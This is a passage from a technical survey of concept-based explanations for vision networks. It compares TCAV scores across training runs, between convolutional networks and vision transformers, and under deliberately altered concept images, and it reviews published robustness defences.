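A unit with no counterpart in another network may still correspond to a combination of that network's units. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer unit from a weighted sum of about five units in the other network, with moderate error. For a second-layer unit, they needed two or three. Predictions for the later layers were poor, for reasons they did not understand. They concluded that small groups of units cover the same subspaces in different networks, but the individual units within those groups differ. Some features appeared in some networks but not others.

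Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested subspaces more strictly. They record each unit's activations over many images as a vector. Two groups of units from different networks match if weighted sums of each group's vectors can approximate every vector in the other group, with an error of at most a fraction ε of that vector's length. They trained five copies of several VGG and ResNet networks and looked for the largest match in each layer. In most convolutional layers of the deeper networks, almost no units belonged to any match. Layers near the input and some near the output matched better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shared images and the shared labels.

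They left open whether the networks really differ or whether subspace matching is a poor measure. The measure's strictness explains at least part of the result. If a unit's activations have mean zero and their best prediction has a correlation of 0.89 with them, the remaining error is √(1 − 0.89²) = 0.46 times the length of the unit's activation vector. The unit therefore fails to match at any ε below 0.46, although most of its variation is predictable.

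Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, measure that predictable part and apply it to concepts instead of single units. For each class, they proceed as follows:

1. They cut images into patches and record each network's activations for every patch.
2. They factorise one network's activations into ten concepts, with a number for how strongly each concept appears in each patch.
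3. They train a linear regression to predict those numbers from the other network's activations.
4. They correlate the predicted and actual numbers on new images. A correlation near 1 means that the other network contains the same concept in a linearly readable form.

The regression deals with the coordinate problem. Its predictions don't change if the second network's units are reordered, or if they are rescaled, since Kondapaneni and colleagues standardise the activations. A rotation could still change the result somewhat, because the regression has a penalty that favours using few units.

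To check that the method detects a missing concept, researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on photographs of birds with pink squares added. In the first network's training set, the square appeared on 70% of the images of common eiders, which helped identify that class. In the second network's training set, it appeared on half the images of every class, so it carried no information about the class. The second network's activations did not predict the first network's pink-square concept (correlation near 0), but they predicted two other eider concepts well.

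They then compared one ordinary bird network with four variants, using the last layer:

| What changed in the second network | Similarity of concepts |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | High |
| 169 classes of waterbird left out of the training data | Slightly lower |
| Photographs of cars added to the training data | Much lower |
| Training on ImageNet before the birds | Lowest |

Leaving out the waterbirds reduced accuracy on the full set of birds from 34% to 25%, even though the concepts changed little. Kondapaneni and colleagues also fine-tuned vision transformers on the birds after pretraining with DINO or MAE, two methods that learn from unlabeled images. The average similarity was 0.89 between two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds, and 0.80 between a DINO network and an MAE network. The two DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights, so this comparison is weaker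 evidence about training from scratch.

The ResNet-18 result comes from a single pair of seeds, and the networks classified only about a third of the birds correctly. The method also extracts its concepts from the networks, whereas an analyst who uses CAVs chooses the concept in advance. A rare concept that matters to the analyst may not be among the ten that account for most of the variation in a class. Within these limits, the evidence suggests that two runs on the same data share most of their main concepts, and that the training data matters more than the seed.

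### How shared concepts can have unstable scores

The findings on birds and on heartbeats are compatible because they concern different parts of the network. If one run's concepts can be predicted from another's, both runs contain the information. A TCAV score also depends on the gradient, and so on how the upper part of the network uses that information.

Suppose that two runs have the same two activations, s for stripes and m for an upright mane, and that s = m in every training photograph. The runs compute the zebra output as

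h₁ = s

h₂ = 1.2m − 0.2s

The two networks give the same output for every training photograph, and each can predict the other's concepts perfectly. If the positive examples are striped fabrics, the CAV is (1, 0). The sensitivity is then 1 in one run and −0.2 in the other, so the TCAV scores are 1 and 0. If the positive examples are photographs of zebras, the CAV is (1, 1), and the sensitivity and TCAV score are 1 in both runs.

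The training data fixed only the combined effect of stripes and manes on the output, so the random start could determine how the network divided the weight between them. An analyst who isolates stripes is measuring the part that training left open. Cleaner concept images may therefore make results less reproducible, although they describe each single network more accurately.

Something similar may have happened in the ECG study. All five networks had learned to separate AF from other rhythms, but the confound control deliberately removed that difference from the CAVs. This left the effect of irregular timing among non-AF windows, which the training task may constrain less. Jennah and colleagues repeated only the controlled analysis on the retrained networks. If the uncontrolled CAVs were more consistent across seeds, that would support this explanation.

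There is some direct evidence that image models share concepts but use them differently. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that first predict a list of labelled concepts and then predict the class from that list alone. For each dataset, they trained ten such models from the same pretrained vision transformer, using different seeds. They ranked each model's concepts by their influence on its predictions and counted the distinct concepts that appeared in at least one model's top ten.

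On AwA2, a dataset of animals with 85 labelled attributes, the count was 43 for models of nearly equal accuracy. If all ten models qualified, identical rankings would have given 10 and random ones about 61. On bird photographs, the count was 51. The concept predictions varied much less. For two pairs of similar classes, Feng and colleagues report that the average cosine between different models' predictions was 0.80 for two birds and 0.85 for bobcats and leopards.

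The models agree on concepts partly because training pushes them all towards the same concept labels. The count of 43 may also exaggerate the disagreement, since small changes can move a concept in or out of the top ten when many have similar influence. Models can also differ more than changing the random seed shows. When Feng and colleagues explicitly rewarded models for different concept predictions during training, the cosine for bobcats and leopards fell to 0.16 and accuracy on both classes rose slightly.

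When scores differ between two runs, an analyst can narrow down the cause by recomputing them with difference-of-means CAVs, which removes the effect of coordinates. Predicting the concept in each run from the other run's activations then shows whether both networks contain it. If both do and the scores still differ by more than their sampling error, the two networks probably use the concept differently. Each score may then be correct for its own network, but neither describes the architecture.

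## From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Two training runs of one architecture have the same layers, so an analyst can compute a CAV in the same way for both. A convolutional network and a vision transformer (ViT) have different layers. The TCAV formula still applies to the ViT, but the analyst first has to decide which of its activations to use, and that decision can change the score.

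### Patches, tokens and attention

ViT-B/16, a widely used mid-sized model, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into (224/16)² = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds a classification token that does not correspond to any patch. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks, and the final layer computes the class outputs from the classification token alone.

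Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's grid into one list. The 100,352 numbers in the last such layer of ResNet-50 are the responses of 2,048 filters at 7 × 7 positions. The filters are the same at every position and for every picture. A ViT's attention step instead updates each token with a weighted average over all tokens:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ uⱼ

Here uⱼ is what the block extracts from token j. The weights Aᵢⱼ are never negative, add up to 1 for each i, and depend on the picture. Each block does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Token 40 starts as a description of patch 40, but after a few blocks it can contain information from anywhere in the picture.

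Some methods depend on the fixed grid. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) averages a CAV over positions to get one weight per filter, then uses the weighted filter responses to map where a convolutional network detects the concept. An analyst can draw a similar map for a ViT by rearranging its tokens into a 14 × 14 grid. This map shows which tokens carry the concept, but those tokens may lie away from the part of the image that shows it.

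In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a case in DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabelled images. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important features was active everywhere in the picture except on the object. When the researchers removed the object, the feature was no longer active. A map of this feature would highlight the grass around a rabbit, although the feature depends on the rabbit being there.

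### Three ways to read the tokens

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the class output with respect to token i, where token 0 is the classification token. The analyst can compute the CAV from the classification token, from the average of the patch tokens, or from all tokens joined end to end.

| Readout | Length of CAV in ViT-B/16 | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 768 | g₀ · v₀ |
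| Average of the 196 patch tokens | 768 | (Σ gᵢ) · v̄, summed over patches |
| All 197 tokens joined | 151,296 | g₀ · v₀ + Σ gᵢ · vᵢ |

The formula in the second row makes an extra assumption, that the analyst shifts the average by adding v̄ to every patch token. It needs this assumption because the upper part of the network takes in separate tokens, not their average.

For difference-of-means CAVs, v̄ is the average of the vᵢ, and a line of algebra connects the three sensitivities:

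S_joined = S_classification + S_average + Σ (gᵢ − ḡ) · (vᵢ − v̄)

where ḡ is the average patch gradient. The last sum is positive if the network tends to use the concept in the same places where the example images show it, and negative if the two patterns conflict.

A ViT with two patches and tokens of length 2 can show the effect. Suppose the striped examples differ from the random ones by (1, −1) in the classification token, (3, 0) in the left patch and (−1, 2) in the right patch. The patch average is then (1, 1), and the joined CAV is (1, −1, 3, 0, −1, 2). The table gives the sensitivities for four zebra pictures.

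| Picture | g₀ | g₁ (left) | g₂ (right) | Classification token | Patch average | All joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| D | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| TCAV score | | | | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three columns use the same network, zebra pictures and example images. Pictures C and D each get two negative votes and one positive.

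Some readouts fail at the two ends of the network. Before the first block, the classification token is identical for every picture, so its difference-of-means CAV is zero. After the last block, only the classification token affects the class output, so the patch gradients are zero. The patch average therefore gives a TCAV score of 0 for every concept, even if the patch tokens perfectly separate striped pictures from random ones. If the analyst reads the classification token just before the final linear layer, every picture has the same gradient, so the score is 0 or 1, as in many convolutional networks.

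The readouts also differ in how much freedom they leave the classifier. With 100 example images, the exact solutions form a family of 669 dimensions for a single token and 151,197 dimensions for the joined tokens. The images don't determine a unique direction in either case, but the joined vector depends far more on how the estimator selects among the solutions. More negative examples should still reduce the variance, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that it declines as 1/N in a ViT as well.

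### Weighting the tokens by attention

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, propose a score designed for tokens. They fit a logistic regression to individual tokens instead of whole pictures, which gives one CAV of 768 numbers that all tokens share. Each token takes its picture's label, so a patch of plain wall in a striped picture counts as striped. The score then takes four steps:

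1. For each token, compute the ordinary sensitivity gᵢ · v.
2. Multiply it by αᵢ, the attention weight that the classification token gives to token i in that layer, averaged over heads.
3. Average the products over all tokens to get one number per picture.
4. Take the share of the class's pictures for which this number is positive.

They tested ViT-B/16 on four main class-concept pairs: dalmatian and dotted, dog sled and Siberian husky, fire engine and red, and zebra and striped. For each pair they computed 50 CAVs, each from 120 concept images and a fresh sample of 120 images of the other concepts. They scored 200 images per class at every layer and compared the average with 0.5 in a t-test.

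In most cases the expected concept had the highest score in the deeper layers. The husky was an exception, with lower scores for "dog sled". In one sled picture, the regions showing the dogs had strongly negative sensitivities. Eggen and colleagues suspect that the CAV carries too little information for the task or represents something that only appears alongside huskies in the example images. Results also varied within a class. At the sixth layer, one dalmatian's spots had positive sensitivities, while another's were partly negative.

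When Eggen and colleagues ran standard TCAV on the same four pairs under identical conditions, its scores differed from their own. They argue that neither score is the ground truth. The votes behind the two scores can differ only when the attention weights are unequal and the tokens' sensitivities have mixed signs. For example, if two tokens have sensitivities 3 and −1, their plain sum is 2, a positive vote. With attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a negative vote.

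Eggen and colleagues measured both conditions. In early layers the classification token spreads its attention almost evenly, so the weights hardly matter. In deep layers the attention concentrates on a few tokens, but the sensitivities become more similar across tokens, probably because attention has spread the concept information among them. Disagreement is therefore most likely in the middle layers, or in deep layers where the sensitivities are close to zero.

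They argue that attention adds selectivity in the deep layers, where the sensitivities no longer single out any region. But the gradient already accounts for how later steps use each token. In the last block, the classification token receives Σ αᵢuᵢ, so the gradient that reaches token i through this sum already contains the factor αᵢ. Multiplying by αᵢ again counts the same attention twice. The weighted score also has no counterpart in a convolutional network, so it is unsuitable for comparing the two families, even if it is useful within a ViT.

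### Where the concept appears in the picture

Nicolson and colleagues repeated their position test on ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned a model pretrained on ImageNet for 50 epochs on the version of Elements in which some classes depend on location. They compared CAVs from concepts on the left with CAVs from concepts on the right, for the classes "striped triangles on the left" and "striped triangles on the right". The scores varied with the concept's position, but substantially less than in ResNet-50. Nicolson and colleagues call the result preliminary and ask for larger experiments.

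The readout alone could make the effect of position smaller in ViTs, even if they rely on position as much as convolutional networks do. Both networks had to use location to tell these classes apart. Suppose stripes add the same vector u to every patch token that shows them, and each example set fills one half of the picture with stripes. Averaging the patch tokens gives the CAV u/2 whether the stripes are on the left or the right, so the two scores are equal even in a network that uses only the left half. If the tokens are concatenated instead, the CAVs are (u, 0) and (0, u), and the same network's scores can be 1 and 0.

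Tokens can also carry information about their own position, so even an average over them could differ somewhat between left and right. Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the position of DINOv2 tokens in the image. The classifiers were precise up to the eighth of 12 layers, after which their accuracy collapsed. By the final layers, the positional information had shrunk to about two dimensions, roughly a pair of coordinates. If supervised ViTs behave the same way, a position test will give different results in early and late layers of the same model.

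### Why the same relative depth is not the same choice

Researchers often match layers across architectures by relative depth, such as halfway through each network. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared which concepts appear in which layers of four ViTs and ResNet-50. The ViTs had the same 12-block architecture but different pretraining. For each unit, the team found the images that activated it most and used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. They kept only the more reliable labels, covering about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each ViT layer.

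In both families, early layers represent colours, later ones represent textures and materials, and the last ones represent objects, animals and other natural things. In the middle layers, however, ResNet-50 had more units for textures and patterns, and the ViTs had more for objects and natural elements. A CAV for the texture "striped" taken halfway through ResNet-50 would therefore come from a layer in which textures are prominent, whereas halfway through a typical ViT, more of the layer would represent things that have stripes. A lower score in the ViT could then reflect the choice of layer.

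This evidence supports only a modest conclusion, because Dorszewski and colleagues describe the overall trend as very similar in the two families, and they label single units, whereas a CAV can combine hundreds. The ViTs also differed from one another. In the one trained to fill in hidden parts of images, almost half of the labelled units in the middle layers represented textures and materials, a much larger share than in the other three. Pretraining can therefore shift the stage at which a concept is prominent, even when the architecture stays fixed. Fine-tuning can also shift it. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned models to classify blood cells, the share of colour and texture units rose and the share of object units fell.

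Relative depth is also an ambiguous way to match layers between the two networks. The eighth of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, halfway through the network, begins the third stage, where the grid becomes coarser and the number of filters doubles. The sixth of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks is also at the halfway point, but it has the same number of tokens, of the same length, as every other block. Plotting the score at every layer of both networks avoids treating any two layers as equivalent.

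### Directions or regions

Using a CAV means assuming that a concept corresponds to one direction, the same for every picture. Fel and colleagues question this assumption for DINOv2. They began with the usual linear view, in which each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and trained a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 of them. The autoencoder reconstructed each token from at most eight directions and accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations, so the linear view is a good approximation.

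Other findings fitted this account less well. The directions were more similar to each other than near-perpendicular directions would be. The tokens of a single image also varied smoothly along a few dimensions, even after the researchers removed position information. They therefore propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of a few landmarks. A token on a rabbit's fur might combine "rabbit" from the animal landmarks, "brown" from the colours and "fluffy" from the textures. A concept would then be a landmark or the region around it, and an activation would express the concept by lying close to that landmark.

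The output of one attention head is a weighted average of vectors, so it lies inside their convex hull. Multi-head attention adds the outputs of several heads, so the combined output lies inside the Minkowski sum of those hulls.

If the proposal is right, the direction towards a concept depends on the picture's own activations. For example, suppose the landmark for stripes is at (2, 2) and the average random picture is at (1, 1), so the CAV is (1, 1). Suppose also that two zebra pictures have activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), and that the class output has gradient (1, −2) at both.

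| Picture | Direction to the landmark | Change towards the landmark | Sensitivity along the CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | −4 | −1 |
| Share positive | | 0.5 | 0 |

According to standard TCAV, stripes count against the class in both pictures, but moving each picture towards the landmark raises the output for one of them.

Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. Straight lines between two tokens soon leave the area where real activations lie, but paths that move through neighbouring tokens stay inside it. About ten landmarks per image reconstruct its tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder does. The landmarks also tend to activate in groups, as separate mixtures would require.

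All of this evidence could have explanations other than landmarks. Any curved arrangement of activations would pass the path test. The reconstruction test compares landmarks chosen separately for each picture with one dictionary that has to serve all pictures. Since the tokens of one picture vary along only a few dimensions, ten well-chosen directions per picture might reconstruct them as well as landmarks do. The argument from attention doesn't establish a fixed landmark for "rabbit", because the vectors that a head averages are computed from the picture itself, so the shape they span changes from picture to picture. Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis about one model and call the evidence compatible with it, not proof. They also prove that different sets of landmarks can produce the same region, so activations alone aren't enough to identify the correct set.

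The problem also affects convolutional networks. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate concept vector to each image, instead of one to the whole dataset, to separate the part showing the concept from its background. Across six networks, including convolutional networks and ViTs, the vectors for one concept often formed several clusters. The vectors for "car" split into near, middle-distance and distant cars, and those for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A single CAV averages over such clusters in both types of network.

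### Telling the explanations apart

If "striped" scores 0.9 for zebras in ResNet-50 and 0.6 in ViT-B/16, the ViT may depend less on stripes, the readout may have lowered its score, or a single direction may describe stripes less well in the ViT. Any audit that compares a ViT with convolutional networks has the same ambiguity, and more runs can't resolve it.

The readout is the easiest of these to test because the model stays fixed. If the ViT scores 0.5 with the classification token and 0.9 with the patch average, the gap between the architectures is no larger than the gap between two readouts of the same network. Averaging over positions is possible in both families and makes the vectors more comparable, but it can miss some features in DINOv2. The version that Fel and colleagues studied has four extra "register" tokens that belong to no patch, and some features, apparently for lighting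 and motion blur, are active only in those tokens.

The analyst can test the linear direction by comparing the linear classifier with a curved one, such as the concept activation regions that Wenkmann and Garreau also examined. If the curved boundary detects stripes much better on new images in the ViT but not in ResNet-50, the CAV is a poorer summary of the concept in the ViT. Similar accuracies don't show that the CAV gives the right votes, since in the landmark example a straight line could separate the groups well and still give the wrong ones. The analyst can also replace the CAV, for each picture, with the direction from that picture's activations to the average striped example. If the share of positive votes hardly changes, the choice between directions and regions makes little difference to that score.

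The limited evidence available doesn't suggest that linear directions fit ViTs worse than convolutional networks, at least in the last layer. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) fitted ordinary CAVs just before the final linear layer of nine networks. It used pairs of concepts and classes that a language model rated as closely related, so most of the concepts should have a positive influence on their paired class. The average TCAV score was 81.54% for ViT-B and 83.85% for the larger ViT-L, within the convolutional networks' range of 76.15% to 90.00%. Each pair scores 0 or 1 at this layer, and all four percentages are whole multiples of 1/130, which suggests that each average covers 130 pairs. If so, the standard error is about three percentage points, and the study could have missed a small disadvantage for ViTs. These results also don't cover the middle layers, where the two families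 seem to differ most.

If the gap remains after both tests, the two trained models probably use stripes differently. The architecture may not be the cause, because the models often differ in their training as well. In the comparison by Dorszewski and colleagues, ResNet-50 was trained on the ImageNet set with 1,000 classes, the supervised ViT on a much larger version, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images. To test the architecture fairly, researchers would need to train both networks on the same images, with several random starts for each.

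## Tests with deliberately altered concept images

An analyst who tests a convolutional network and a ViT with the same concept images may base both scores on only 40 or 50 pictures, which other analysts may reuse for years. Accidental variation in the examples, of the kind Wenkmann and Garreau measured, scatters the scores in both directions, so averaging over runs reduces it. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of deliberate alterations, because they can shift the scores in the same direction in every run.

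### Altering the positive examples

Brown and Kvinge (2022) ran the first such test in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They made barely visible changes to the positive examples and left the network, the negative examples and the zebra photographs unchanged. To make an important concept look unimportant, they shifted the activations of its pictures towards the average activations for unrelated pictures. To make an irrelevant concept look important, they shifted its pictures' activations towards the average for a relevant concept.

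Their main network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", they used 40 striped pictures and 70 non-overlapping negative sets of 50 random ImageNet pictures each. They prepared a separate altered set for each of several layers, then tested every altered set at every layer with all 70 negative sets, so that the results would not depend on any one negative set.

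The table gives their results for the unaltered pictures, the same pictures with random noise, and four of the altered sets. The columns are the layers where they computed the score, from earlier to later.

| Positive examples | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Random noise added | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Altered for mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
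| Altered for mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Altered for mixed4a | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Altered for mixed4b | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Three more sets, altered for other layers, gave scores between 0.18 and 0.37. Across all four altered sets, the score averages 0.36 when the images were altered for the layer being tested and 0.30 when they were altered for a different layer, so matching the layers brought no advantage.

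In the opposite test, Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures so that the network's internal activations resembled those for "honeycombed" images. All three concepts then scored higher for the class "honeycomb". The size of the effect depended on the class and the layer. The score of "scaly" for green snakes fell only marginally at layer mixed3b but much further at mixed4a.

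### Shorter vectors and different vectors

These figures are the "magnitude" scores Brown and Kvinge used, not TCAV scores. A magnitude score is the average concept sensitivity over the class's images, so it can fall by half without the sensitivity changing sign for any image.

A short calculation shows how. Suppose the alteration moves each striped picture's activations a fraction t of the way towards the average for unrelated pictures. The unrelated pictures and the negatives both come from ImageNet at random, so both averages are close to m₋. The difference-of-means CAV becomes

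(1 − t)(m₊ − m₋)

which is shorter but has the same direction. With t = 0.6, the magnitude score falls by 60% and the TCAV score stays the same. The signs do become less reliable, because the scatter from the negatives doesn't shrink with the vector. An image whose sensitivity was twice the noise voted "positive" in 97.7% of runs. With a ratio of 0.8, it does so in 78.8%. The averaged TCAV score therefore drifts towards 0.5 but doesn't cross it.

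Real alterations don't move activations in a straight line, and Brown and Kvinge used classifier CAVs, so their vectors must have changed direction to some extent. As a check, they generated pictures from the CAVs before and after the alteration, using a method that depends only on the vector's direction. Apart from odd colours, the two sets looked alike. They rightly conclude that such pictures are a poor way to detect tampering, but the likeness also suggests that much of the original direction remained. All the altered scores in the table are positive too, so by their definition stripes still raised the zebra output on average. They judged significance against CAVs from random images, but the table omits the scores for those CAVs.

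A comparison between two concepts is easier to reverse. Suppose the zebra output rises at a rate of 3 from random pictures towards striped ones and at a rate of 1 towards dotted ones. With dotted pictures as the negatives, the sensitivity to "striped" is 3 − 1 = 2. If someone moves the striped pictures 80% of the way to the random average, the rate for stripes falls from 3 to 0.6. The sensitivity becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, although stripes on their own still have a positive effect. Brown and Kvinge observed this kind of reversal for zebras, with "dotted" outranking "striped" after the alteration in every layer they tested.

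Moving one concept towards another changes the direction directly. The new sensitivity is

(1 − t) S_corgi + t S_honeycombed

If the original values for a honeycomb image are −1 and 3, the sign changes once the corgi pictures have moved a quarter of the way. He and colleagues confirmed that the ordinary TCAV score is vulnerable to this version. When they used Brown and Kvinge's method to push "dotted" towards "striped" in GoogLeNet, the TCAV score for "zebra" at the targeted layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96.

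### How much plain noise explains

Random noise on the striped pictures lowered the magnitude score from 0.90 to 0.62 at mixed3b. At the other three layers the score fell by 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01, and the last two falls are within the reported margins of error. Noise accounts for at most a fifth of the fall that the altered sets caused at these three layers, so it is not the main cause there. At mixed3b noise accounts for about half.

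Brown and Kvinge go further and conclude that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker, and so probably vulnerable to natural differences between image collections. A sharp fall at one of four layers, for one concept and one class, is weak evidence for that. The score at mixed3b with unaltered images was also higher than at the other layers, and noise brought it down to their level, so the unaltered score may be the one that needs explaining.

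The control is also flawed because only the positives received noise. This gave the classifier a new way to tell the groups apart, as happens when positives and negatives come from different collections. Adding the same noise to the negatives would largely remove that difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who swapped whole probe datasets, provide better evidence of natural brittleness.

### Transfer to other networks

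An attacker may not know which network an analyst will test. Brown and Kvinge took striped pictures they had altered for InceptionV1 and used them to compute CAVs in two other networks trained on ImageNet: MobileNetV2, at three layers that had been sensitive to stripes, and a ViT, at blocks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The magnitude score for "zebra" fell significantly at every layer or block tested except the ViT's block 4.

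The same pictures also disrupted faceted feature visualisation, which uses a CAV to steer generated images towards a concept. On a standard measure of difference between image sets, two clean runs were 0.26 apart, while the altered run was 1.39 from one and 1.34 from the other.

The transfer test covered only one pair of concept and class, so it can't show how often alterations transfer between networks. It does show that one set of altered concept images can change the scores of both networks in a comparison between architectures. The two scores may not fall equally, so the difference between them can be distorted even when both networks use the same images.

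### Altering or selecting the negative examples

Brown and Kvinge left the negative images for later work. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues warned about these arbitrary images and supported the warning with a demonstration on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They chose whether to raise or lower the concept sensitivities for each of three classes, then manipulated the CAV accordingly. Two different choices gave clearly different sensitivity distributions in the same layer.

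Schnoor and colleagues manipulated the activations directly, without finding images that would produce them. The difference-of-means CAV is m₊ − m₋, so an attacker who can set m₋ to any value can obtain any vector. Real photographs allow far fewer values of m₋. Schnoor and colleagues call their demonstration a worst case and leave the general question of robustness open. It is still unknown how far someone could move a score by altering real negative images.

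An analyst can inflate a score without altering any images by computing ten scores with different sets of negatives and publishing only the highest. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This selection adds about 0.09 to the score for the support vector machine at "layer2" of ResNet-50, where a single run had a standard deviation of 0.06, and about 0.37 for the concept "female" in the income network, where the standard deviation was 0.24. Publishing the scores from every run prevents this.

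### Altering the images being explained

The third possible target is the set of class images used to compute the TCAV score. Kim and colleagues tested this in an appendix to the original TCAV paper. They altered images until the network classified them as zebras, starting from essentially random noise in one case and from a photograph without a zebra in the other. The network was 100% confident in the first case and 99% in the second, but the TCAV scores for the altered images had a different distribution from those for real zebras.

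They suggest using this as an alarm, with an analyst recording the usual distribution of scores for each class and comparing suspicious images with it. They add that this may not be enough for a defence. A single image gives only a positive or negative result per CAV. If, for example, 90% of real zebra images are positive for stripes, an alarm triggered by a negative result would go off for one real zebra image in ten. The attacker in the test also wasn't trying to imitate the usual scores.

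Later work supports the premise that altered images produce different activations in a network. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) altered images from eight classes to fool five convolutional networks. The cosine similarity between the activations before and after the alteration fell with depth, and was close to 0.2 in the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet for two types of attack. The changes in activations also shared components when the target class was the same, whatever the original class, which would help a detector. However, the study found its concepts by factorising the activations, so it didn't measure TCAV scores.

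Altering an image may also change concept strength only slightly. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes *ConceptLens*, a detection tool that compares the strength of concepts in original and altered images. When aeroplane pictures were altered with "bird" as the target class, the strength of the concept "Airplane" shifted only subtly.

### Vectors from perturbed examples

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) proposed an early defence. Before computing a CAV, they slightly perturbed both groups of examples to make the network more confident in its predictions. This moved the groups further apart. They also averaged the vectors from ten classifiers. To test the result, they ranked images along the CAV over 50 random seeds and measured recall, the percentage of images with the concept that the ranking retrieved.

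| Network and concept | Mean recall, ordinary CAV | Mean recall, perturbed examples | Standard deviation, ordinary | Ordinary divided by √10 | Standard deviation, perturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18.35 | 76.83 | 11.08 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| VGG16, tail | 51.92 | 80.60 | 20.85 | 6.59 | 6.40 |
| ResNet-18, fins | 43.89 | 62.34 | 19.28 | 6.10 | 6.04 |
| ResNet-18, tail | 67.26 | 77.11 | 14.79 | 4.68 | 4.17 |
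| ResNet-18, fur | 56.11 | 71.83 | 17.87 | 5.65 | 4.62 |
| AlexNet, fins | 36.87 | 64.72 | 22.16 | 7.01 | 11.02 |
| AlexNet, tail | 41.79 | 60.06 | 14.56 | 4.60 | 5.23 |

(The published "fur" results for VGG16 and AlexNet are identical in every digit, so the table leaves them out.)

The √10 column roughly estimates the standard deviation that averaging ten independent classifiers would give without any perturbation. It is close to the observed standard deviation in most rows, so much of the gain in stability may come from averaging. Averaging also removes noise from the vector, which could explain part of the rise in recall. However, Soni and colleagues saw no further improvement with 100 classifiers, where simple averaging should have helped again.

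Despite the method's name, the paper never tested it on deliberately altered concept images. It altered only the test images, and found that these stayed closer to the new CAV than to an ordinary one. This is not clearly an advantage, because if an altered shark picture makes the network recognize something else, a vector that still detects fins describes less accurately what the network is doing.

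### The robustness of the global vector

He and colleagues propose another defence, a global vector that combines the CAVs of several layers. They reason that an attack on one layer will affect this combination less. After they pushed "dotted" towards "striped" at layer mixed5a, the scores for "zebra" were as follows.

| Method | mixed5a, before | mixed5a, after | Mean over layers, before | Mean over layers, after |
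|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Global vector | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The global score moved less, but the means undermine the case for fusion, which can't offset a disturbance that most layers share. If only mixed5a had changed, the ordinary mean would have risen by at most 0.22, even with just two layers. It rose by 0.29, so the altered pictures must have affected other layers too, as happened in Brown and Kvinge's tests.

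A fairer comparison is with the score of "striped", the concept that the altered pictures were made to resemble. Without the attack, its mean was 0.78 under ordinary TCAV and 0.70 under the global vector. The attack therefore moved "dotted" about nine tenths of the way to "striped" under ordinary TCAV and about half of the way under the global vector. The global vector gave some protection, but the test covered only one concept, one class and one targeted layer. The attack was also designed for ordinary CAVs, and an attacker who knew about the fusion could target the fused vector instead.

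### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts and derives the class from that list. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) showed that small changes to an input image could remove concepts from the list, add false ones, or do both, without changing the predicted class. For example, a knee X-ray could keep its correct severity grade but be falsely reported as showing bone spurs. Models that learned concepts and classes together were more vulnerable than models that learned the concepts first.

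*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It compares a standard ResNet-50 with a bottleneck version on generated images, which were altered either by changing the generator's internal code, which varies the image continuously, or by switching named concepts on and off. With random changes to bird images, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than the standard model at every strength, but only the difference for five switched concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Under deliberate attack, the bottleneck model was more robust than the standard model to changes in the code but less robust to changes in the concepts.

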